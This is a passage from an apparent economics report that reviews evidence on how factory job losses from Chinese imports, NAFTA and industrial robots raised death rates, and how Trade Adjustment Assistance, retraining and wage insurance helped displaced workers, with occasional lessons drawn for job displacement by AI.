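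White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among older white men. Death certificates did not show how many of these men had worked in the car industry. Some of the younger men may have been hoping for jobs at the plant, and Venkataramani and colleagues suggest that worse expectations about the future could have contributed to the deaths. In counties with less manufacturing, they found a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect.

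### Overdoses in counties exposed to Chinese imports

Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied whether Chinese imports had a similar effect across the country. Like Charles and colleagues, they measured exposure by the tariff increases that Congress ruled out in 2000. For each county, they averaged these increases across industries, weighting each industry by its share of local jobs in 1990. They counted services as zero because services face no tariffs.

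In a 2018 draft, Pierce and Schott report that the average gap was 2.2 percentage points in a county at the 25th percentile of exposure and 10.5 points in one at the 75th. They found that nearly four-fifths of the variation in the gap between industries came from tariff rates that Congress had set in 1930, so lawmakers could not have chosen those rates in response to factories' troubles in the 1990s.

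Moving a county from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised overdose deaths by 2 to 3 per 100,000 people in each year after the change, a large increase relative to the 2000 average of 5 per 100,000. Overdoses had not been rising faster in the more exposed counties before 2000. Unemployment in those counties also rose after the change, and more people left the labor force.

The extra overdose deaths were among white people, mostly aged 20 to 54. White people held 84 percent of manufacturing jobs, only slightly more than their 82 percent share of the population. Pierce and Schott suggest that white workers may have had more to lose because they held more of the best-paid factory jobs. The estimates for other racial groups were also less precise because those groups were concentrated in fewer places.

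The effect on other causes of death is less clear. Pierce and Schott found no effect on suicide, alcohol-related liver disease or any of sixteen broad groups of illnesses, but their earlier draft from 2016 reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties. The finding about overdoses deserves more confidence than any claim that Chinese imports affected only overdoses.

### Deaths after the trade agreement with Mexico

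The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in January 1994 and removed most trade barriers between the United States, Mexico and Canada over 10 to 15 years. For the United States, it mainly changed trade with Mexico, because trade with Canada was already mostly free of tariffs. The shock to the national economy was small. American tariffs on Mexican goods averaged only about 2 percent in 1993, and trade with Mexico was worth about 1.4 percent of national income.

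Some industries were much more exposed than others, however. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated each commuting zone's exposure from three numbers:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × Rⱼ × τⱼ

The first term is industry j's share of jobs in area i in 1980. Rⱼ measures how strongly Mexico specialized in exporting that industry's products, and τⱼ is the American tariff on them in 1990. Suppose clothing factories provide 5 percent of an area's jobs, Mexico's specialization score for clothing is 2, and the tariff is 10 percent. Clothing then adds 0.05 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.01 to the area's exposure. With a tariff of 1 percent, it would add only 0.001, because the industry would have little protection to lose.

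Finkelstein and colleagues rescaled this measure so that one unit equals the difference in average exposure between the most and least exposed quarters of zones. They compared zones with similar amounts of manufacturing but different manufacturing industries. From 1994 to 2008, one unit of exposure raised the annual age-adjusted death rate by an average of 1.93 percent. The average American lived in a zone with an exposure of 0.35, which implies an increase of 0.68 percent (0.35 × 1.93), or about 6 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people at 1993 death rates.

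Death rates in more and less exposed areas followed similar paths before 1994, then diverged as tariffs came down and employment fell. One unit of exposure raised deaths by 1.0 percent on average up to 2000, and by 2.7 percent from 2001 to 2008. In a separate study, *The Silk Road of Ashes*, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026) estimate that death rates at ages 25 to 55 rose by 2.1 percent in high-exposure areas compared with low-exposure areas.

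#### Who died, and of what

Men who were 25 to 44 when the agreement began had the largest percentage increase in death rates. Their death rate rose by 8.9 percent in the most exposed quarter of areas relative to the least exposed, compared with 0.9 percent for men 65 or older. But older people die at much higher rates, so people who were at least 65 in 1994 accounted for about half of the extra deaths. Three-quarters of those older people were women, most of them widows.

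Few of these widows could have lost a factory job. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that some had depended on money from children or grandchildren who lost such jobs. In national surveys, widows over 65 received about twice as much money from younger relatives as married women of the same age did. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, since the surveys do not show that the money stopped.

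Deaths from nearly every major cause increased, and deaths from infectious disease rose especially sharply. Deaths of despair rose too, but they were a very small share of the total. People in exposed areas also reported worse health and smoked more. Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in the share of people with health insurance, but Noghanibehambari and Fletcher list falling coverage as one possible reason for the deaths.

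The rise in so many causes of death is hard to reconcile with Pierce and Schott's finding that Chinese imports affected only overdoses. Finkelstein and colleagues also estimated that a 1-percentage-point increase in an area's exposure to Chinese imports raised total deaths over ten years by about 2.5 percent. An extra 2 or 3 overdose deaths per 100,000 would raise total deaths by only about 0.3 percent. The two studies measure exposure differently, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that other causes of death also contributed to the increase.

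Research that counts only deaths of despair may therefore miss most of the harm. In *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries*, Bor, Raquib and colleagues (2026) calculated how many fewer people would have died each year across the whole country if it had matched the death rates of 17 other rich countries. Deaths of despair, meaning those from drugs, alcohol and suicide, explained only 24 percent of the growth in these excess deaths between 1999 and 2022. Diseases of the heart and circulation were the largest single cause of the excess deaths.

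#### Weighing the deaths against the gains from trade

Finkelstein and colleagues also asked whether the deaths outweighed the economic benefits of the agreement. Earlier research had estimated that it permanently raised wages, after allowing for prices, by 0.11 percent. They used this approximation:

Net effect ≈ 0.11% + (change in life expectancy) × (v + 1/(γ − 1))

Here v is the value people place on a year of life, as a multiple of their annual spending, and γ measures how much they dislike risk. Finkelstein and colleagues set γ to 2, so the last term equals 1. They estimate that the agreement shortened the remaining life expectancy of a 45-year-old man by about 0.093 percent. If v is 5, the net effect is 0.11 − 0.093 × (5 + 1), a loss worth about 0.45 percent of his annual spending. If v is 2, the loss is about 0.17 percent.

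The researchers describe this calculation as highly stylized. It assumes that areas with no exposure were unaffected, and it leaves out possible gains from new technology and investment. *NAFTA and Mortality* (2026), a blog commentary, objects that the study measures only competition from Mexican imports, while the agreement also increased American exports and made some American industries more competitive. This is a fair criticism of the study's title and net figure, though the wage estimate already accounts for lower prices. It does not weaken the finding that more people died in the exposed areas.

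The commentary also proposes a comparison with Canada, where factories had to compete with the same Mexican goods. This could show whether stronger social programs prevent such deaths.

### Whether migration explains the deaths

Migration can raise an area's death rate, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no significant fall in the population of exposed areas and no sign of a change in its mix of ages and sexes. If official figures missed some departures, the population counts would have been too high, and the true increase in mortality would have been larger than estimated.

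Venkataramani and colleagues likewise found no change in migration after car plants closed. Pierce and Schott cite research showing that young people did leave areas exposed to Chinese imports, but mostly 7 to 10 years later, whereas overdoses increased soon after 2000.

Pierce and Schott had no data on whether the healthiest people within each age group were the ones who left. The Pennsylvania study avoids this problem because it followed the same men whether or not they moved. Migration is therefore unlikely to explain most of the extra deaths.

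### Opioid supply and economic decline

Some researchers blame the overdose deaths on the supply of drugs rather than the loss of jobs. Ruhm argues that the availability and regulation of drugs explain more of the variation in overdose deaths than economic and social conditions do. OxyContin, a strong prescription painkiller, went on sale in 1996. If its maker happened to promote it most heavily in factory towns, researchers could mistake the effects of the drug for those of trade.

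Pierce and Schott tested this by controlling for how many types of opioid law each state passed between 2006 and 2012. Their results barely changed, but these laws came several years after overdoses started to rise in exposed counties, so they are a weak measure of the earlier opioid supply. In a stricter test, they controlled for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. Overdoses still seemed to rise, but the estimate became much less precise.

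Finkelstein and colleagues used a better measure of early OxyContin supply: each area's cancer death rate in 1990, since the drug's first marketing concentrated on areas with a lot of cancer. When they controlled for this rate, the effect of the trade agreement on total deaths stayed about the same.

Opioids also cannot explain the jump in deaths among the Pennsylvania men, who lost their jobs between 1980 and 1986, at least ten years before OxyContin appeared. They cannot easily explain why the trade agreement led to more deaths from infectious disease either.

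For overdoses, drug supply and economic decline probably made each other worse. Pierce and Schott suggest that people in struggling counties may have been more vulnerable as painkillers became easier to get. Job loss may also have increased the local drug supply. Pierce and Schott found that disability payments rose in exposed counties, and applying for benefits may have brought some laid-off workers into contact with doctors who prescribed opioids. *Numbing the China shock* (2020), an article from the American Economic Association, raises the possibility that others started selling drugs to make money.

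Venkataramani and colleagues also warn against using their results to play down the role of opioid supply. The number of overdoses that follow a plant closure may depend heavily on which drugs are available, so the American figures could be a poor guide to places or periods with fewer opioids.

### Why recessions and trade shocks have opposite effects

To compare trade shocks with recessions, Finkelstein and colleagues calculated how much the death rate changed for each percentage-point fall in an area's employment rate. They did this for the two trade shocks, the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 and ordinary yearly changes in employment.

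| Source of the fall in employment | Share of the fall in manufacturing | Change in deaths per point of employment lost |
|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Ordinary yearly changes | 33% | −0.35% |
| Trade agreement with Mexico | 82% | +1.44% |
| Chinese imports | 91% | +1.54% |

A one-point fall in employment thus raised deaths by about 1.5 percent when trade caused it, but reduced them by about 0.5 percent when a downturn did. The trade shocks fell mostly on manufacturing and the downturns mostly on other sectors. This may explain the difference in deaths, but trade shocks and downturns also differ in many other ways.

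The Great Recession provides a stronger test because it hit factories hardest in some areas and other employers hardest elsewhere. Finkelstein and colleagues found that each point of employment lost in manufacturing raised deaths by 1.4 percent, while each point lost in other sectors reduced them by 1.1 percent. In a typical area, manufacturing accounted for 15 percent of the lost employment, so the combined effect was roughly 0.15 × 1.4 − 0.85 × 1.1, a fall in deaths of about 0.7 percent. On these figures, a downturn would raise the death rate if manufacturing made up more than about 44 percent of the lost employment.

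Finkelstein and colleagues then combined these recession results with each trade shock's mix of job losses to predict its effect on deaths. They predicted a 1.1 percent rise in deaths for each point of employment lost to the agreement with Mexico, and 1.4 percent for each point lost to Chinese imports. Both predictions are close to the estimated effects, which the researchers did not use to make them. The prediction for Mexico is too imprecise to rule out zero, but the one for China is much more precise. Together, these results are good evidence that the effect on deaths depends on the type of job lost.

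#### Possible reasons for the difference

Why factory jobs matter is much less certain, and Finkelstein and colleagues call their own two explanations speculative. The first is that the effect on deaths depends on who loses work, not on the industry. Manufacturing employs many men aged 25 to 44, the group whose deaths rose most after the trade agreement. But the researchers' analysis of the Great Recession, which separated these men from everyone else, counts heavily against this explanation. Losses of factory jobs raised deaths whichever group had held the jobs, while losses of other jobs reduced deaths even when men aged 25 to 44 had held them.

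The other explanation is that factory workers lose better jobs, which tend to pay more, last longer and have stronger unions, so their next job is more likely to be worse. This fits the large earnings losses among displaced workers in Pennsylvania. However, studies that isolate the effect of income on death rates, including studies of lottery winners, mostly find little or no benefit from extra money. If factory workers die because their next job is worse, lost status or security may matter as much as lost pay.

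Pierce and Schott also suggest that trade shocks are sudden and their effects last for years, while jobs usually return after a recession. A similar difference could apply within the Great Recession if factory jobs came back more slowly than others, but the comparison of sectors does not show whether it does.

None of these ideas explains why losing jobs outside manufacturing would save lives. Earlier research on recessions found that death rates fell by similar percentages at all ages, so most of the lives saved were those of elderly people who had no job to lose. Cleaner air is one possible cause, but closing factories should clean the air too. Finkelstein and colleagues found no effect of the trade agreement on pollution, though only 234 counties had complete data. Until researchers know why the two kinds of job loss affect deaths differently, it will be hard to apply these results to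 deaths linked to industrial robots, or to predict whether deaths would rise or fall if AI displaced office workers.

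## American aid for displaced workers: retraining and wage insurance

If losing a factory job can cut people's earnings for years and shorten their lives, effective help would be very valuable. For sixty years, the main American program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade was Trade Adjustment Assistance. It paid for retraining and for extended unemployment benefits. From 2002 it also offered some older workers wage insurance, which made up part of the difference in pay if they took a lower-paid job.

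The better recent studies suggest that the program helped its users considerably, but it did not reach most of the workers who had lost their jobs to imports.

### Sixty years of expansion and cuts

As a member of a presidential commission in 1954, David McDonald, the head of the steelworkers' union, proposed aid for workers displaced by trade. The other members voted it down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the idea as a senator and later, as president, made it part of his plan to lower tariffs. Congress created the program in 1962. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the program could bring a worker's income up to 75 percent of their former wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training.

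To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years the government received 26 petitions and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969.

Congress loosened the test in 1974, as part of a law that gave presidents more power to negotiate trade deals. Officials approved about 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. President Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the payments in 1981, and his administration also became stricter about approving petitions. The Department of Labor denied about 60 percent of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85 percent in 1981, according to *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982), a review by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. Applications also fell, and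 one expert thought many workers wrongly believed that the program no longer existed.

Later expansions often came with trade deals too. After the 1994 agreement with Mexico and Canada, the program covered workers whose plants had moved to those countries. In 2002, Democrats demanded more aid in return for their votes on another trade law. The broadest expansion came in 2009, during the Great Recession, when Congress opened the program to service workers and made wage insurance permanent. The program approved about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

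Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers approved before then. Its history suggests that displaced workers had limited leverage of their own. They got more help when politicians needed support for freer trade, and they lost it when that bargain broke down. Unions had long distrusted the arrangement, and by the 1970s they were calling the program "burial insurance" because it paid workers after their jobs had gone and did nothing to save those jobs.

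### From layoff to benefits

Workers could not simply apply for the program when they lost their jobs. In the 2000s, as Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, and D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, describe it, the process had four steps:

1. Someone filed a petition with the Department of Labor within a year of the layoff. Groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of all petitions and employers filed 36 percent. The rest came from unions and state job centers.
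2. A federal investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoff, using confidential company records if necessary. A plant qualified if imports had reduced its sales, if its owner had moved production abroad, or if it was a supplier or customer of an affected firm.
3. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone laid off from that plant became eligible, whether or not they had signed it. The approval covered layoffs from about a year before the petition to two years after the decision.
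4. The state asked the employer for a list of workers and wrote to them. To receive extended unemployment benefits, they then had to enter full-time training or obtain a waiver.

Workers who completed all this received fairly generous aid. From 2001 to 2016, the median recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended benefits.

The process could stall at several points. GAO found that decisions took 32 days on average in the three fiscal years before mid-2007, but 153 days in the quarter after the 2009 expansion took effect, nearly four times the legal limit. These longest waits came during a severe recession, when the Department of Labor had too few staff to handle the surge in petitions. Even a quick decision could come late, because the review began only after someone filed a petition. D'Amico and Schochet report that participants often started receiving services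 many months after losing their jobs. Those who entered training sooner did better afterward, though they may have differed in other ways.

Much of the delay came from having to prove that trade had caused each layoff. A factory might be losing sales to imports and installing new machines in the same year, and the investigator had to judge which had caused the layoffs. Workers who lost their jobs only to machines did not qualify. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1992) found that flaws in the investigations had kept many workers from getting help they were due. Aid reserved for people displaced by AI would have the same problem, probably worse, because a firm can adopt AI while also losing customers or cutting costs for other reasons.

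### Whether retraining raised earnings

The most widely cited evaluation, conducted for the Department of Labor by the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, was discouraging. The researchers compared participants in the program with other unemployment benefit claimants who were not eligible for it, matching the two groups on age, education, earnings, local area and many other characteristics. Most people in both groups had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006.

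For the first two years, participants earned much less than the comparison group, mainly because so many were in training. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up, earning about $3,300 less than the full comparison group but about the same as the people in it who had used up their unemployment benefits. Only 37 percent of the trainees employed by then worked in the occupation they had trained for. Participants' total income over the four years was lower, even counting the program's payments. Equitable Growth reports that the evaluation put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

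The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited this result in urging Congress to let the "costly and ineffective program expire."

Hyman reached a much more favorable conclusion by using a quirk in how the Department of Labor handled petitions. Supervisors assigned them mainly according to which investigators had time, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting aid for reasons unrelated to their job prospects. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases that they approved, then followed about 300,000 displaced workers through earnings records. In simplified form, the calculation is:

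Effect of approval = (difference in average earnings) / (difference in approval rates)

An investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient raised a petition's chance of approval by about 6 points. If workers assigned to the more lenient investigator earned $300 a year more on average, and only 6 in 100 of them were approved because of that assignment, the implied gain for those workers would be $300 / 0.06, or $5,000 a year. Hyman's full calculation also adjusts for industry and for how experienced and specialized each investigator was.

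Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training. Ten years after the decision, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from spending more time in work. Their yearly advantage disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

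In counties with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. The earnings gains seem to have gone mostly to people who moved, although movers may have had better prospects to begin with. If moving mattered, retraining worked partly by getting people to places where employers were hiring, and it would be less useful if AI reduced hiring everywhere at once.

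#### Why the evaluations disagree

Workers chose whether to enroll in the program, and those who expected to find a job quickly had little reason to spend two years in training. If participants already had worse prospects, the Mathematica study would have made the program look worse than it was. Matching people by age and past earnings cannot fully correct for this. Hyman's approach largely avoids the problem because it compares everyone covered by an approved petition with everyone covered by a denied one, whether or not they enrolled.

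The Mathematica study also covered an unlucky period. About half of its trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while many in the comparison group had returned to work before it. About half of the participants received income support but no training paid for by the program. They did worse than the trainees, so the overall result does not isolate the effect of retraining.

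D'Amico and Schochet suggest that four years may have been too short to see the full benefit. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Hyman found higher earnings soon after training ended.

Hyman's study is more convincing on cause and effect than the other study, but it applies to a narrower group. It measures the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would have approved and a strict one rejected. The workers also came mostly from stand-alone rural factories and earned less than $50,000 a year.

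Hyman also estimated the social rate of return, the interest rate at which later earnings gains would repay the costs of training. The rate was 9.1 percent if raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy an extra 25 cents, and zero if the extra cost is 75 cents. Even on the favorable evidence, retraining was at best a moderately good investment.

### Wage insurance after age 50

Older workers have fewer years to use new skills. From 2009, those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024). For most of the program's life, total payments could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year.

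A machine operator whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year and reach the limit after two years. If the new job paid only $26,000, the operator would receive payments at a rate of $12,000 a year and reach the limit after ten months.

Wage insurance makes a low-paid job more attractive, so workers have reason to search harder and accept an offer sooner. It could also harm them by drawing them into poor jobs that they keep after the payments stop.

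To find out which happened, Hyman and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with workers who lost them just before. But disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. They therefore looked for the same change at 50 among workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had denied, who could get disability insurance but not wage insurance.

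Two years after the layoff, the employment rate among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher for those just over 50 than for those just under 50. Among denied workers, it was 7.7 points lower for the older group. The difference between these two gaps, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance. Nearly half of that estimate rests on the assumption that, without wage insurance, employment among approved workers would have dropped at 50 as it did among denied workers. A test at age 55 supports this assumption. Disability rules loosen at 55, as they do at 50, but wage insurance does not change, and employment among approved workers fell at 55 by about as much as it had among denied workers at 50.

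Wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than workers just under the age limit, who earned $68,630. That gain of about 27 percent excludes the insurance payments and came mostly from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people took worse jobs. They suggest that workers who accepted offers sooner avoided the lower wages that employers tend to offer the long-term unemployed.

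Hyman and colleagues estimate that the program more than paid for itself. For each eligible worker, the government spent about $2,970 on payments and $149 on administration. It got back $10,818 through higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, a net saving of about $7,700.

These results are unusually good for a program of this kind, but they depend somewhat on which workers the researchers included. The main estimates come from layoffs where the researchers expected many people to use wage insurance. With looser or stricter versions of that rule, the four-year earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000. Similar programs in Germany and Canada had modest or unclear effects, perhaps because their rules kept people out. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job, and Canada required them to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the American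 program, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that.

Wage insurance might also work less well on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3 percent of Americans filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so those who were could return to work faster without noticeably reducing other people's chances of finding a job. If most displaced workers had it, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled, and employers might offer lower wages. The program helped people find work sooner but had no detectable effect on whether they found it within four years. Wage insurance can do little for people who cannot find any job, and there could be many of them after mass displacement by AI.

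### How many displaced workers the program reached

The program covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Chinese imports alone may have eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early and middle 2000s. At 130,000 a year, the program would have covered about 910,000 people in seven years. Only about half of eligible workers in the Mathematica study received a significant service, and at that rate around 455,000 of the 910,000 would have received one.

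This comparison is rough. The program also served people who lost jobs to imports from other countries, so it reached fewer workers displaced by Chinese competition than these figures suggest. But fewer than 2 million people were laid off, since much of the decline came from young people not entering factory work. Any program that requires a layoff will miss people who were never hired, and there could be many of them if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

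The program fell short in how many people it helped, not in how much it spent on each. Between 2009 and 2022, it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 displaced workers, or about $27,000 per person.

Some eligible workers no doubt found jobs quickly and did not need help, but others did not know it was available. In one survey, only about 53 percent of eligible workers knew about wage insurance. Just over 30,000 people received it between 2009 and 2021. Many more workers never became eligible because nobody filed a petition for their plant or an investigator rejected it. One remedy was to approve a whole industry once three of its petitions had succeeded within 180 days. GAO's 2007 testimony to Congress, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, estimated that this could double the number of eligible workers.

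People who lost income without losing a job, such as shopkeepers in factory towns, got almost nothing. After the trade agreement with Mexico, Congress set up a fund for affected communities, but it received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out.

### Whether aid softened the political backlash

Politicians wanted Trade Adjustment Assistance partly to protect their trade policies. Richardson's *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974* lists the program's goals as easing workers' transition, compensating them and helping to "bleed political pressure for protectionism." Equitable Growth reviews three studies that suggest it had some success in reducing that pressure.

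Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 presidential election, using applications to Trade Adjustment Assistance to measure job losses from trade. Voters turned against the party in power more strongly when jobs were lost to foreign competition than when they were lost for other reasons. The reaction was larger where the government had denied aid to a greater share of applicants. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found in 25 years of data that counties with more successful petitions for aid were less likely to ask for tariffs. Denied petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump won a slightly smaller share of the vote in counties where a larger share of petitions was approved, in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election.

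These findings agree, but none proves that the aid itself changed people's votes. Counties differ in their industries, unions and employers, all of which can affect both approval rates and politics. Hyman found, for instance, that petitions filed by companies were about 22 percentage points more likely to be approved than those filed by state job centers. Margalit checked whether the government had denied more petitions in Democratic areas, and found that this did not explain the result. A stronger test would compare votes in areas whose petitions went by chance to lenient investigators with votes in areas whose petitions went to strict ones.

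The estimated loss of $53,802 per participant leaves out any benefit the program may bring by making trade deals easier to pass. D'Amico and Schochet calculate that even a modest contribution to passing such deals would outweigh the program's costs. But that benefit would go mostly to the rest of the country, and the same deals could put more factory workers out of a job.

The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 won votes in protected areas without bringing back jobs. Adjustment aid seems to have been riskier for politicians, since applications alone did not calm voters and denials may have made them angrier. A government that promised help to people displaced by AI and then turned most of them away could therefore face a stronger backlash than the job losses alone would cause.

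## Industrial robots in the United States: jobs, deaths and turnout

Trade Adjustment Assistance did not help workers who lost their jobs only because of automation. Yet of the changes that cut American factory employment, the spread of industrial robots is probably the most similar to displacement by AI. Robots took over tasks people had been doing, often in industries whose output was still growing.

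An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly, without a human operator. This definition excludes elevators and cranes. The number of industrial robots in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, an increase of about one robot per 1,000 workers.

### Measuring exposure to robots

The standard estimates of what these machines did to local labor markets come from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They had no count of the robots in each commuting zone, only national counts for 19 industries, so they built a shift-share measure:

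Eᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × Aⱼ, where Aⱼ = ΔRⱼ / Lⱼ − gⱼ × (Rⱼ / Lⱼ)

As in the formula for Chinese imports, the first term is industry j's share of jobs in area i. Aⱼ is the growth in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry (ΔRⱼ / Lⱼ), minus the robots per 1,000 workers it would have added just by expanding. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated the second number by multiplying the industry's output growth (gⱼ) by its initial number of robots per 1,000 workers (Rⱼ / Lⱼ).

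Suppose an industry goes from 2 robots per 1,000 workers to 10 while its output grows by 50 percent. Aⱼ is then 8 − 0.5 × 2, or 7. If the industry provides 10 percent of an area's jobs, it adds 0.7 to the area's exposure.

American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect employment directly. A carmaker might automate because its union has won higher wages, or put off buying robots because of a recession in Detroit. To isolate improvements in the technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the average growth in robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in adopting robots. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that it might be a poor guide to the United States. They also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived.

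This method would fail if some other shock had hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Acemoglu and Restrepo found little sign of one. The industries that added the most robots were generally not those facing the most Chinese competition, and the areas that robots later affected had followed normal trends in jobs and wages from 1970 to 1990.

A bigger concern is that the car industry's share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure. The comparison is therefore largely between car-making regions and everywhere else, and other problems in the car industry could be mistaken for effects of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by separating exposure from the car industry and exposure from other industries. Each unit lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points if it came from the car industry and by 0.37 points if it came from other industries.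 The similar estimates are reassuring about jobs, but the test does not cover deaths or voting, which later studies examine using the same measure.

### Effects on jobs and wages

One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other areas. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of those jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost income. Men's employment fell more than women's, and no education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate. About three-quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for it.

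The national effect was probably smaller than the local estimates imply because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally. The country added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so the total loss would be about 400,000 jobs, compared with 756,000 using the local estimate. The lower figure depends on several assumptions, including that robots cut the cost of the tasks they took over by 30 percent. Chinese imports reduced employment about 2.5 times as much as robots did, according to the local estimates.

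In the model, robots replace people in some tasks, but they also make production cheaper, which increases demand for labor in the tasks people still do. In the United States, the replacement of workers reduced demand for labor more than cheaper production increased it. Industries that installed more robots paid a smaller share of their income to workers, even as their output grew. Advanced AI might leave few tasks for people to do, in which case even very large savings could add little demand for labor.

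### Why German factory workers mostly kept their jobs

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States but no overall loss of jobs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to German employment records from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced factory employment about half as much as in the United States, but the loss was offset by new service jobs, mostly in local firms that served other businesses. Slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), put the factory loss at two jobs per robot.

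Workers already in the affected factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role with better pay. Factories cut employment mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. More young people also went to university, so they may not have been worse off in the long run. Workers who had to leave their plants earned less afterward and did not easily recover.

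Müller and coauthors found better outcomes for young workers. They tracked employment at firms before and after they adopted robots and found that it fell for no age group and that young workers gained the most from the new jobs. Both results could be right if firms with robots took business from competitors, which then hired fewer beginners. A comparison of whole areas would include those competitors.

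Unions may be part of the reason German workers fared better. In the 2021 study, factory job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. The 2018 slides also point to retraining within firms and to laws that make dismissals costly. German employees can elect works councils, which employers must consult before dismissing anyone. These councils could well have encouraged firms to move people into new roles. But the regional comparison uses union strength, so it cannot isolate the councils' effect, and areas with strong unions may differ in other ways.

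It is also unclear whether workers took lower wages in exchange for this security. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the research by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, concluded that they did, and that robots raised productivity without raising average pay. The 2021 version found instead that workers who stayed at their plants earned more.

New roles inside the factory were only part of the adjustment. *Training or Retiring?*, the German research center CRC TRR 190's summary of a later study, reports that robots led more manufacturing workers to retire early, and that participation in training rose in local services but not in manufacturing. The early retirements therefore put some of the cost on the public pension system. Germany also exported more than six times as much robotics equipment per worker as the United States did, an advantage most countries could not copy.

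### Deaths in areas with more robots

Robots also raised death rates, according to *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022). The study used Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure and covered working-age Americans from 1993 to 2007. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and 4 more per 100,000 women of that age, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

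Deaths from overdoses, suicide, homicide, and diseases of the heart and circulation increased, though the pattern varied by age and sex. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, a research brief by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, reports that overdose deaths increased most among men aged 30 to 54 in manufacturing counties. It estimates that robots account for 12 percent of the national rise in overdose deaths over the period.

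These results fit the earlier evidence that losing factory jobs raises death rates, and they suggest that this happens whether imports or machines cause the losses. However, so much of the variation in robot exposure comes from the car industry that the study may have picked up some of the same deaths as earlier research on car plant closures.

#### Where the safety net was stronger

Robots had a smaller effect on suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. State labor laws seemed to matter too. Outcomes were worse in states with right-to-work laws or lower minimum wages. According to the brief, overdose deaths also rose less in counties with more college graduates and stronger community ties.

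Government support would probably prevent some of these deaths, because unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage and Medicaid can pay for treatment of addiction or depression. But the study could not assign benefits at random, and states with generous programs also differ from others in their incomes, unions and health care. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a safety net helps, but a poor basis for estimating how many lives a particular increase in benefits would save.

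According to the brief, robots raised overdose deaths more in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids. This is unexpected, because economic decline would seem most dangerous where painkillers were easiest to get.

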